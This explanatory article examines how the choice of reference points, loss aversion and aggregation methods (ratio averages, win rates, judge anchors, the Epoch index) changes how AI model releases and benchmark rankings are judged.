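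Other ways of pooling the evidence give lower figures. The discussion paper *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier analyses. One covered 109 estimates from studies of how consumers choose between brands, which is probably the closest match to choosing an AI model, and arrived at 1.49 or 1.73 depending on the statistical model. The other used the raw data of 17 articles and arrived at 1.31. All three figures are above 1.25, but 1.31 is only just above it and would put the new model's value at −0.5.

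Averages also hide large differences between people. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Someone who weighs losses and gains equally should refuse, but 60% accepted, compared with 28% of a group of students. Economists had predicted that 31% of the students would accept, and expected the general public to behave the same way. Across three representative surveys, about half of the participants had an *L* below 1. This matters for the older estimates because many of them come from students.

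People who run businesses may differ in the other direction. *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* (2026) reports interviews with owners and managers in a competitive industry. Of these, 74% had an *L* above 1 and 30% had an *L* above 3. A manager with an *L* of 3 would put the new model at −14 and a member of the public with an *L* of 0.5 would put it at +6, so they could disagree about whether the model is any good even if they agreed on all three scores.

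These studies mostly concern money, and their findings may not apply to points on a coding test. But the main result below doesn't depend on the value of *L*.

### Why the better model always has the higher value

The old model scored 60, which is a gain of 0 over itself and 18 points below the rival, so its value is *V*(60) = 0 − 18*L*, or −36 with *L* = 2. The new model's value is −6, so replacing the old model with the new one is worth +30, even though both values are negative.

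This is true of any improvement as long as two conditions hold. One is that *v* is increasing, which means that a larger difference always has a larger value. The other is that the references stay the same. Suppose the new score *s*′ is higher than the old score *s*. Then for every reference *r*,

*s*′ − *r* > *s* − *r*, and so *v*(*s*′ − *r*) > *v*(*s* − *r*).

The new model has the higher value against each reference, so summing over all the references gives *V*(*s*′) > *V*(*s*), which completes the proof.

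Prospect theory normally assumes that *v* is increasing. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) includes this assumption in its formal statement of the theory, so value rises with the outcome on both sides of the reference point. Loss aversion makes *v* steeper below the reference point, but it still slopes upwards.

In the example, the improvement is worth (10 − 8*L*) − (−18*L*) = 10 + 10*L*. It grows as *L* grows:

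| *L* | Value of old model (60) | Value of new model (70) | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −9.0 | +6.0 | +15.0 |
| 1 | −18.0 | +2.0 | +20.0 |
| 1.31 | −23.6 | −0.5 | +23.1 |
| 2 | −36.0 | −6.0 | +30.0 |
| 3 | −54.0 | −14.0 | +40.0 |

The people who think least of the new model therefore value the upgrade most. The same ten points count both as a gain over the predecessor and as a smaller shortfall against the rival, and a loss-averse person cares a great deal about reducing a shortfall.

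The proof also covers more realistic versions of *v*. People tend to be less sensitive to a change the further it is from the reference point, so going from 20 points behind to 19 matters less than going from 1 point behind to level. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) confirms this pattern for both gains and losses in 812 estimates from 166 papers. To account for it, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version raises each difference to the power 0.88 before applying their *L* of 2.25. This makes the new model worth −6.4 and the old one −28.6. The improvement is still positive, at 22.2, though smaller than the 32.5 that the straight-line version gives for the same *L*.

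It also doesn't matter if someone cares more about one reference than another, provided that the weights are positive and don't change. A developer can still influence whether the new model counts as a success by choosing which references to print. Adding an older model that scored 50 raises the new model's value by 20 points, from −6 to +14, so it changes from a failure to a success. The old model's value rises by 10, from −36 to −26. The improvement is now worth 40 instead of 30, so the extra reference has changed its size but not its sign.

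Someone who cares only about which models the new one beats is a borderline case. For them, an improvement can be worthless but not harmful. Their *v* is flat except at the reference, so a rise from 61 to 70 would be worth nothing, since both scores beat 60 and lose to 78.

### When the references change between verdicts

People rarely judge the old and new models against the same references, because they judged the old one when it came out. Suppose the leading alternatives at that time scored 50 and 55. The old model scored 60, so its value was 10 + 5 = +15. A year later the new model scores 70, but the references are now the old model at 60 and a rival at 78. The new model's value is −6, which is 21 lower than the old model's value was, even though the new model scores 10 points higher.

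| | Judged against 50 and 55 | Judged against 60 and 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (60) | +15 | −36 |
| New model (70) | +35 | −6 |

The new model has the higher value in both columns, as the proof requires. The reviews, however, correspond to the +15 at the top left and the −6 at the bottom right, and the difference between those two values combines the improvement in the model with the rise in the standard.

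There is more than one way to separate the two effects. By today's standard, the better model adds 30 and the tougher references subtract 51. By the old standard, the better model adds 20 and the tougher references subtract 41. Both calculations total −21 and show that the model improved and the standard rose, but they attribute different amounts of the fall to the tougher references. An analyst who reports a single figure should therefore say which set of references it uses.

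A model's value can fall even when the model doesn't change. For someone who judged Claude Fable 5.2 only against the best rival on Epoch's index, its value fell from +5 to about 0 in the eight days after its release.

*Searching for the Reference Point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020) makes the same distinction for choice under risk. Reference points are compatible with expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice, as long as they stay fixed, but a conflict can arise when each option has its own. Suppose people expected one model to score 85 and it scores 80, while they expected a second model to score 50 and it scores 55. With *L* = 2, the first is worth −10 and the second +5. A person who cared only about gains and losses would then choose the model that scores 55 over the one that scores 80.

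Few people would do this. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory avoids predicting it by adding the ordinary benefit of the outcome to the feeling of gain or loss. If each point is worth 1 in ordinary benefit, the totals are 80 − 10 = 70 for the first model and 55 + 5 = 60 for the second, so the better model has the higher total. But a large enough disappointment could still reverse the order. If people had expected the first model to score 95, its total would be 80 − 30 = 50, which is lower than the second model's 60.

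### When models trade one ability for another

The proof compares two scores on a single test, but most models have strengths and weaknesses. Suppose model A scores 80 on coding and 60 on writing, and model B scores 70 on both. Take *L* = 2 and count both tests equally. Someone who uses A sees B as a loss of 10 on coding and a gain of 10 on writing:

value of B, judged from A = −20 + 10 = −10.

Someone who uses B sees A as a gain of 10 on coding and a loss of 10 on writing, which also comes to −10. Each model has a value of 0 when measured against itself, so whichever model is the reference ranks higher. Changing the reference therefore reverses the order, even though every score stays the same. Such reversals are central to Tversky and Kahneman's 1991 theory, which explains them by the greater weight people give to losses and disadvantages.

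With equal weights, the two models are equally good, at 140 points each. A newcomer who compares both with a model that scores 60 on each test would value both at +20. Loss aversion can also keep people using a model that is worse overall. If an update raises B's writing score to 75, B totals 145 points and A 140, but a user of A still sees a gain of 15 and a loss that counts as 20. B's writing score would have to rise above 80 for that user to prefer B.

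Shoppers show a similar pattern. *Reference dependence, loss aversion and brand choice* analyses shop scanner data with a model in which buyers compare each brand with a reference on several attributes. This model predicted purchases better than a standard model without reference points, and buyers gave more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. People who use AI model A may sometimes have a simpler reason to stay with it: coding matters more to them than writing. In that case they are right to stay, whether or not they are loss averse.

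The value of an improvement can't reverse if the new model is at least as good as the old one on every test and better on at least one, because it then has the higher value whichever reference is used. Reversals therefore require a trade-off between tests, but such trade-offs are common. For example, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it on software engineering. A developer that wants existing users to welcome an upgrade therefore has good reason to avoid making anything worse, even for larger gains elsewhere.

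### When the ability is unwelcome

For people who would prefer a lower score on a test of hacking, *v* decreases as the score rises, so a score above a reference counts as a loss and a score below it as a gain. Suppose the scores 60, 70 and 78 come from such a test. With *L* = 2, the new model is worth −20 against its predecessor and +8 against the rival, a total of −12. The old model is worth 0 + 18 = 18, so the rise from 60 to 70 is worth −30.

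This reversal comes from a change in whether more of the ability is better, not from the references. The same proof works with the inequality reversed. A higher score now has a lower value against every reference, so no choice of reference could make the rise an improvement.

For some abilities, a higher score is not always better. The best refusal rate, for example, is high enough to keep a model from helping criminals but low enough to keep it useful to everyone else. Suppose the ideal is to refuse 10% of a set of borderline requests. A rise from 4% to 9% is then an improvement, while a rise from 9% to 20% makes the model worse. To judge whether a change in such a score is good, readers need to know the target as well as the reference models.

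### Whether only outcomes count

On the day of the release, users of the predecessor can move from a model that scores 60 to one that scores 70, and users of the rival still have a model that scores 78. The 8-point shortfall against the rival has so far counted as a loss, but nobody drops from 78 to 70 unless they choose to switch.

This suggests a different way to value a release, which is to ask what each person can now do that they couldn't do before. A user who is free to choose any model was already using the rival, because it was the best available. The benefit to that user is

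max(new, rival) − rival = max(70, 78) − 78 = 0,

where max means the larger of the two scores. Other users are tied to the developer, perhaps because their employer has approved only its models. The best they had before was 60, so they gain 10. If 300 of 1,000 users are tied in this way, the release is worth 3 points per user on average. Giving each of them a value of −6 would suggest that the release had harmed all 1,000 people, when it helped 300 and left the rest where they were.

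The two approaches also give different values for the improvement itself. The sum of gains and losses is +30 for the step from 60 to 70 whoever the user is, but that step is worth nothing to someone who will keep using a model that scores 78. Loss aversion is a poor measure of how much good the release does, though it may describe how a reviewer feels about the new model.

Even in Kőszegi and Rabin's model, which is built on loss aversion, a person who knows exactly what each option offers picks the one with the greatest ordinary benefit. Gains and losses affect behaviour only under uncertainty. In an experiment with stakes of up to a week's pay, Baillon and colleagues found that more than 60% of participants used as their reference either what they already had or the best result they could be sure of. Both references would be the rival's 78 for a user who is free to choose and 60 for a tied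 user. This suggests that the person most likely to compare the new model with both the 78 and the 60 at once is an onlooker who uses neither.

The formula can understate the benefit if it uses only total scores. Suppose the new model solves 70 of a test's 100 tasks and the rival solves 78, with 65 solved by both. The new model then solves 5 tasks that the rival can't. Someone who has access to both, and can tell which answer is right, can now solve 83 tasks instead of 78 (ignoring any that only the predecessor could solve). With the same totals, the benefit to a free user could be anywhere from 0 tasks, if the new model fails every task the rival fails, to 22, if it solves all of them.

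Price can also change which model is better for a user. Suppose a user would give up 15 points to avoid paying for the rival, but only 3 to avoid paying for the new model. After subtracting those points, the new model wins by 67 to 63. The rival in the formula should therefore be the best model that a particular user can get and afford. For a hospital that has to run AI on its own computers, this might be the best downloadable model, even if closed models score higher.

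### When a release takes something away

The outcome-based view seems to imply that a release can never hurt the people it is meant for, since they can ignore it. That is true only if everything they had before is still available. Developers often withdraw an old model after its replacement comes out, and the benefit then becomes

best model available after the release − best model available before it,

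which can be negative.

Suppose the old model solved 60 of 100 tasks, and the new one solves 70, including 55 of those 60. If both stay available, a tied user who can recognise a correct answer can get 75 tasks solved, 15 more than before. If the developer withdraws the old model, the user can get 70 solved, which is still 10 more than before but 5 fewer than with both models. Someone who used the old model only for the 5 tasks that the new one fails has lost everything they used it for, even though the system card reports a 10-point gain.

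Even a small loss of this kind can leave a user worse off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 stuck to what it believed under pressure less often than Sonnet 5 did. A user who cared mainly about that would be worse off if Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 5, even if they were not unusually loss averse. The shortfall against Sonnet 5 would be an actual loss to this user, because they would otherwise still have that model.

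A shortfall against the rival can also become a real loss. An employer might replace the rival with the new model to save money, leaving its staff with a model that scores 70 instead of 78. Or a buyer might see only "+10 over our previous model" in an advertisement, assume the new model is the best available, and switch from the rival, losing 8 points because the developer left out that comparison. The claim that nobody loses 8 points is true only if people choose for themselves and know the relevant scores.

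The outcome-based view faces a harder test when people compete with each other. Suppose two law firms bid for the same clients, and one is tied to the developer's models while the other uses the rival's. The first firm cares partly about how its model compares with the other firm's. The new release helps by cutting its deficit from 18 points to 8. But if the rival's developer releases a model that scores 95 in the same month, the deficit grows to 25, and the first firm may lose clients even though its model is better than before. The stronger reference model then leaves the firm actually worse off, although its own upgrade was still worth having, since without it the deficit would have been 35.

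## When changing the reference changes the order of models

Subtracting the same reference score from every model's score can't change which model comes first. But evaluators often divide by the reference's score instead, count how many other models each model beats, or ask an AI judge to compare every model's answers with those of one fixed model. With any of these methods, two evaluators who test the same models on the same questions can get opposite rankings because they chose different references. The reversal comes from the arithmetic, so it can happen even if nobody is loss averse.

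### Averaging ratios

Suppose model A scores 20 on a coding test and 80 on a writing test, and model B scores 40 on both. An evaluator who wants a single figure might divide A's scores by B's and take the average:

(20/40 + 80/40) / 2 = (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25.

This makes A look 25% better than B. But dividing B's scores by A's gives

(40/20 + 40/80) / 2 = (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25,

which makes B look 25% better than A. The trouble is that doubling a score adds 1 to the ratio, while halving it takes away only 0.5. A model that doubles the reference's score on one test and halves it on another therefore comes out ahead, whichever model it is.

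The same thing can happen when the evaluator divides both models' scores by those of a third, such as a predecessor:

| Reference (coding, writing) | A's average ratio | B's average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Model B (40, 40) | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Model A (20, 80) | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| A predecessor weak at coding (10, 40) | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| A predecessor weak at writing (40, 10) | 4.25 | 2.50 |

If you divide a new model's score on each test by the reference model's score and average the ratios, the tests on which the reference did worst count the most, because dividing by a small number gives a large ratio. A developer that reports its average percentage improvement over its predecessor is using this method, so one very low score by the old model can make the new model look much better overall.

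People who compare computers ran into this problem decades ago, because they often express a machine's speed as a ratio to that of a standard machine. *How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) recommends the geometric mean instead of the ordinary average. To find the geometric mean of *n* numbers, one multiplies them together and takes the *n*th root. For A divided by B this is √(0.5 × 2) = 1, and for B divided by A it is also 1, so the two models tie. In general, if *a*, *b* and *r* stand for the scores of A, B and the reference,

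GM(*a*/*r*) / GM(*b*/*r*) = GM(*a*) / GM(*b*).

The reference cancels out, so everyone who uses the geometric mean gets the same order.

The order given by the geometric mean may still be wrong. If each test has 100 tasks, A solves 100 of the 200 and B solves only 80, but their geometric means are equal. Critics of the method made a similar point about computers. A machine that runs two programs in 1 second and 100 seconds has the same geometric mean as one that runs each in 10 seconds, though the first takes 101 seconds in total and the second takes 20. A single score of zero also makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are.

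The result can also depend on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. Suppose B scores 41 on both tests instead of 40. Its geometric mean is then 41, slightly better than A's 40. But A fails 80% of one test and 20% of the other, so its geometric mean failure rate is 40%, which is much better than B's 59%.

When every test is scored out of 100, the evaluator can avoid ratios and compare the average scores, which are 50 for A and 40 for B in the original example. This works if a point on the coding test is worth as much as a point on the writing test.

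### Win rates over a set of models

A five-point difference may mean much less on an easy test than on a hard one, so it often isn't clear how to compare points across tests. One way around this is to count only which model did better on each test.

Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* is a widely used framework for running many benchmarks on many models. Its early leaderboard ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of the other models that a model beats on each test, averaged over all the tests. The other models are the reference set, and adding more can change the order of the models already in it.

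In the table below, model A scores 10 points higher than model B on two tests and 10 points lower on a third.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average score | Win rate with only A and B | Win rate with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 50 | 68.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65.0 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55.0 | – | 0.44 |
| D | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52.0 | – | 0.11 |

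When A and B are the only models, A beats B on the first two of three tests, so A's win rate is 0.67 and B's is 0.33. Models C and D score below both on the first two tests and between them on the third. With all four models, A beats everyone on the first two tests and nobody on the third, so its win rate stays at 0.67. B beats two of its three opponents on each of the first two tests and all three on the third, so its win rate rises to (0.67 + 0.67 + 1) / 3 = 0.78, which puts it ahead of A even though neither model has changed.

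Adding only C would have produced a tie at 0.67. Adding nine such models would have raised B's win rate to 0.93. Each added model widens B's lead in rank over A on the third test, while A stays one place ahead of B on the other two.

C and D also trail B on every test, as smaller versions of B might. Developers commonly release a model in several sizes, so an evaluator who includes the whole family can unintentionally raise the largest model's rank. This happened in an early version of HELM, where a model from OpenAI and a large model from Cohere swapped places at the top depending on whether a smaller Cohere model was in the set. A developer could also raise its model's rank deliberately by submitting slightly worse copies of it.

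Mean win rate violates a condition that social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, calls *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The condition requires the order of A and B to depend only on how each voter ranks A against B, regardless of the other candidates. Here the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates. Adding C and D reverses the overall order of A and B, even though A still beats B on two of the three tests.

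The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, any rule for combining voters' rankings into an overall ranking must either copy one voter, sometimes contradict a unanimous preference, or sometimes let the order of two candidates depend on how voters rank the others. The same limit applies to any formula that combines rankings of models from different tests. An evaluator who wants to respect unanimous results without letting a single test decide everything must either accept some dependence on the other models or use more information than rankings. The average scores in the table use more information, and they keep A 3.3 points ahead of B whatever other models are present.

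Win rates are still useful for weighing gaps on tests that don't share a common unit. If thirty models score between A and B on one test and none do on another, the gap on the first test is probably more important, and the win rate gives it more weight. But in the example, every gap between A and B is 10 points, so C and D don't help show which of the two is better. Some later HELM leaderboards use averages. For instance, the Arabic leaderboard that Stanford CRFM published in December 2025 reports each model's mean score on seven benchmarks.

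### Comparing every model with one anchor

Some tasks, such as writing a letter or explaining a joke, have no answer key, so evaluators often use an AI judge, a language model that reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Comparing every pair of models is expensive, since 20 models make 190 pairs. Popular benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard therefore compare each model only with the same anchor model and rank the models by how often their answers beat the anchor's.

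Ranking models by comparing each one with a single anchor model assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If B is the anchor, A beats it and C loses to it, so A comes first. If A is the anchor, C comes first, and if C is the anchor, B comes first.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked in AlpacaEval for non-transitive preferences, where a judge prefers model A to B and B to C, but not A to C. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare every pair among 20 models. AI judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers had the judge compare each pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the results.

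The judge's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of individual prompts when it compared three models of very different ability, and on 8.5% when it compared three similar models. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, the figure was 21% to 23%. These percentages treat a nearly even preference as a tie, so they include milder inconsistencies, such as preferring A to B and B to C but rating A and C equal. Without that rule, the figures for both judges fell below 3%.

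Most of the inconsistency seems to come from the order in which the judge sees the answers. For the three similar models, Xu and colleagues found non-transitive preferences on 68 prompts, and on 67 of these the order had swayed at least one comparison. They argue that the judge's reasoning also contributes. The one remaining prompt is weak evidence for this, but asking the judge to reason in writing before choosing raised the number of non-transitive cases to 153, even though it made the judge less sensitive to order.

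Averaging over all the prompts removed the outright cycles, but one appeared when Xu and colleagues used a single judgement per prompt, with the answers in random order. In that cycle, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Rankings can change even without a full cycle, because an anchor-based ranking depends on the size of each win. In the careful version of the experiment, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their direct comparisons. But against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%, so an evaluator who used Claude 3 Opus as the anchor would rank GPT-4 Turbo higher.

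Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the anchor in turn and got 20 rankings. Only four models (20%) had the same position in every ranking. On average, 61% of models kept their position between any two rankings. These measures are strict, since a swap between neighbours changes the position of two models. They show that positions are unstable, but not how far models moved.

Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, and use the Bradley–Terry method to convert the results into one strength score per model. They checked the ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between pairs of anonymous answers. AlpacaEval's standard ranking put 17 of the 190 pairs of models in the opposite order to Chatbot Arena, and the round-robin ranking did so for 13. Both rankings were corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.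 The improvement is small for about ten times as many comparisons. A shorter version matches each new model with opponents of similar strength, so that adding one to a list of 20 takes about 5 matches instead of about 20. They found that it performed almost as well as the full tournament.

A tournament ranking depends less on any one reference model than an anchor-based ranking does, but it still depends on which models take part. When every pair meets equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks the models by total wins, which gives the same order as mean win rate. If the four models in the earlier example played a tournament with each test as one match, A would win 6 matches and B would win 7, so B would rank higher despite losing two of its three matches against A.

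### The best model makes a poor anchor

An evaluator who can't compare every pair of models has to choose an anchor to compare them all against. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found that the best model available is close to the worst choice, though it is the obvious candidate.

They used Arena-Hard v2.0, which has 500 difficult questions from real users and 250 creative writing prompts. Five AI judges compared all 231 pairs of 22 models on every prompt, making 866,250 comparisons in total. For each judge, the researchers built one ranking from all the pairs and 22 more that each used a single anchor, then counted how closely the anchor-based rankings agreed with the full one. The results for four of the anchors, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, were:

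| Anchor | Pairs ranked differently from the full ranking (of 231) | Informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| o3, the strongest model | 21 | 45.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model | 20 | 50.9% |
| o3 Mini | 6 | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, a middling model | 5 | 57.8% |

OpenAI's o3 was the worst anchor for all five judges. With one judge, using o3 put 39 pairs of models in a different order from the full ranking. The pattern was similar on AlpacaEval, where the researchers tested 11 models. The best anchors put 1 of the 55 pairs in the wrong order, while the worst, the weak model Falcon 40B, put 11 in the wrong order. The second worst was the preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, which AlpacaEval uses as its standard anchor.

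The reason is that a very strong anchor beats nearly everyone. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, and a prompt on which every model loses can't show which of them is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative if two models get different verdicts against the anchor on the same prompt. A simple calculation shows why middling anchors do better. If two models each have a chance *p* of beating the anchor, independently of each other, the chance that exactly one of them does is

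2*p*(1 − *p*).

This is 50% when *p* is one half, but only 18% when *p* is 10% or 90%. (The shares in the table are higher than this partly because the judges also distinguished between narrow and clear wins.)

Uninformative prompts make it hard to tell similar models apart. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts, meaning those where their verdicts differ. An evaluator needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a one-sided test at the 5% significance level. With o3 as the anchor, only 45% of prompts are informative, so the evaluator needs 617 / 0.45, or about 1,370 prompts in total. Even the most informative anchor requires about 1,010, and Arena-Hard has only 750. Taking the size of each win into account lowers the requirement for an average anchor from 1,143 to 930, which is still more than Arena-Hard has.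 If the better model does better on 60% of the informative prompts, a total of 341 prompts is enough even with o3.

With 750 prompts and o3 as the anchor, the benchmark can detect a difference between two models if one does better on at least about 57% of the informative prompts. With o3 Mini as the anchor, the threshold is about 56%. So the choice of anchor makes only a small difference to the benchmark's sensitivity, and a shortage of informative prompts probably doesn't fully explain why o3 did so badly. When the researchers varied the number of prompts, the average anchor's agreement with Chatbot Arena caught up with the full tournament's at about 600 prompts, but o3's stayed far behind.

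The tournament between all the models agreed with human votes only slightly more than a single anchor did on average. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the tournament ranking disagreed with Chatbot Arena on about 25% of pairs, and single-anchor rankings disagreed on an average of 26%. The ranking anchored on o3 disagreed on 34%, so avoiding a bad anchor helped much more than comparing every pair. The choice of anchor also mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Replacing the best judge with the worst lowered the correlation with the human ranking by 0.18, while replacing the best anchor with the worst lowered it by between 0.18 and 0.31, depending on the judge.

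Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest using no outside anchor for up to three models, because comparing every pair takes no more judgements than comparing each model with an anchor. For a longer list, they recommend an anchor from the middle of the group and a trial run to check that it is informative. Ten prompts were enough to identify the worst anchors. The middle depends on which models are being ranked, so a list of only leading models needs a strong anchor, which has to be replaced as the models improve.

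A developer that wants to know whether its new model beats the best rival should still compare the two directly. But it is a mistake to rank ten other models by comparing each one with that rival when they all lose to it.

### Scales with one ability per model

An evaluator using Bradley–Terry gives each model a strength, choosing the strengths that best fit the observed results. The chance that one model beats another follows the formula CAISI uses for the chance that a model solves a task, with the opponent's strength in place of the task's difficulty. A model that is 1 unit stronger than its opponent should win 73% of the time, and one that is 2 units stronger should win 88%. Elo ratings, used in chess, express the same idea on a scale with larger numbers.

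The formula uses only differences between strengths, so adding 100 to every strength doesn't change the predictions. The results therefore don't determine where zero should be, and the evaluator can put it anywhere. This choice can't affect a capability gain, because the added amount cancels out when one strength is subtracted from another, just as a shared reference score does.

CAISI's method and the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index are both item response models. The Epoch method uses an AI model's overall score on each benchmark rather than its answers to individual questions.

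The index has to deal with a table that is mostly empty, because few models have taken every benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted an early version of the method to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible combinations. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the current version gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

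1 / (1 + e^−α(*C* − *D*)).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model therefore needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. This makes ARC-AGI better at separating models near that difficulty, while WeirdML can compare models over a wider range.

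Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. If it had set GPT-5 to 200, the gap between them would be 70 points instead of 20, and every other gap would also be 3.5 times as large, but the order of the models would stay the same. Percentage differences in the index are meaningless because they also depend on how Epoch sets the scale. GPT-5's value is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but it would be 67% higher if Epoch subtracted 100 from every value. The two fixed models have no margin of error, and the margins for all other models describe the uncertainty in their position relative to those two.

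The set of models and benchmarks in the data can affect the result, unlike the zero point. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so a model's value may shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new results for other models.

The effect can be larger when two models were scored on different tests. Suppose model A scores 60% on one test, model B scores 60% on another, and the two tests separate models equally well. The only link between them is a third model, which scored 50% on A's test and 40% on B's. B's test must then be harder, so B ranks above A. If the third model had scored 40% on A's test and 50% on B's, A would rank above B. When many models link the tests, their peculiarities mostly average out, and Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four benchmark scores in an informative range. But the order of two models with few tests in common still depends partly on other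 models.

The choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. In the same way, adding near copies of a model to a ranking by win rate gives more weight to comparisons with that model.

### What a single dimension hides

Bradley–Terry can't represent a rock-paper-scissors cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time, the best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate in every match. Someone who saw only the strengths would conclude that the models are interchangeable, even though each usually beats one of the others.

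The Epoch index has the same limitation. Its formula assumes that a model with higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark, which is partly why such an index gives one consistent order of models.

The assumption is roughly right. Epoch AI compared model rankings across 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at programming too.

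Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the combinations of benchmarks that best account for the differences between models. The most important is a general one that gives every benchmark a positive weight, and it accounts for about half of the variation. The next is a much weaker pattern in which models do well at agentic tasks and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fit this pattern best were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that fit it least were all OpenAI's. The pattern is only borderline significant, but it matches what Anthropic was known to be concentrating on.

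Ho and colleagues found similar specialisation when they compared models' actual scores with those their method predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A single overall ranking could therefore mislead a buyer who needs a model to work with images. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and hacking, which help such a buyer, but the order of models may again depend on which index one reads.

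A one-dimensional scale also encourages people to compare gains at different levels. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) objects that the statistical model's assumptions determine the size of a step, as with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

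Converting scores on Epoch's index to time horizons doesn't affect which of two models ranks higher, but it can change which of them improved more. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of time horizon. Suppose that relationship holds throughout and a model at 100 can do one-minute tasks. If one developer's model goes from 100 to 110, its time horizon rises from 1 minute to 4. If another's goes from 140 to 148, its time horizon rises from 256 minutes to 776. The second model gained fewer points, but its time horizon grew by 520 minutes, compared with 3 for the first.

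## How people and firms judge a result that is both a gain and a shortfall

If a new model scores 70, its predecessor scored 60 and a rival scored 78, a reader could compare the 70 with each earlier score separately, weighing the gain of 10 against the shortfall of 8. Or they could compare it with a single standard that blends the two, such as their average of 69. If shortfalls count twice as much as gains, the separate comparisons add up to 10 − 16 = −6, while the blended one gives +1. Whether the new model is a disappointment therefore depends on how people combine references. Psychologists have studied this mostly with salaries, gambles and personal goals, so applying their results to AI models is an inference.

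### Separate comparisons or a blended standard

Ordóñez, Connolly and Coughlan (2000), in *Multiple reference points in satisfaction and fairness assessment*, told participants about a salary offer to a hypothetical business school graduate and the offers one or two similar graduates had received. Participants rated how satisfied the graduate would be with the offer and how fair it would seem to the graduate.

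Satisfaction with a salary offer fell more when another graduate was offered a higher salary than it rose when the other graduate's offer was lower by the same amount. When there were two other graduates, this asymmetry appeared around both of their salaries. If people had compared the offer with a blend of the two salaries, the asymmetry would have appeared only around their average, so Ordóñez and colleagues concluded that people compare the offer with each salary separately.

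The fairness ratings had a different pattern. Participants thought the offer much less fair when others received more, but also somewhat less fair when others received less. Receiving more than someone else therefore made the graduate more satisfied with the offer but made the offer seem less fair. Whether a comparison is favorable can depend on the question asked as well as on the reference.

If people weigh gains and shortfalls equally, it's impossible to tell whether they compare a result with each reference separately or with the average of the two. In the example, the separate comparisons then add up to 10 − 8 = +2, twice the blended +1, and the two methods always agree on the sign. For loss-averse people, a good test is to move the references closer together without changing their average. References of 68 and 70 also average 69, so the blended comparison for a score of 70 still gives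 +1, but the separate comparisons now give 2 + 0 = +2 instead of −6.

Carter and McBride (2009), in *Experienced Utility versus Decision Utility*, analysed how satisfied people were with real winnings. In each of 25 rounds, 36 participants tried to match five coins chosen by a computer and kept the coins they matched, which were worth a dollar for every eight. They knew how likely the computer was to choose heads, and most could also see how much others had won. After each round they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. The reference point that best explained the ratings was a blend of past winnings, other people's winnings and expected winnings.

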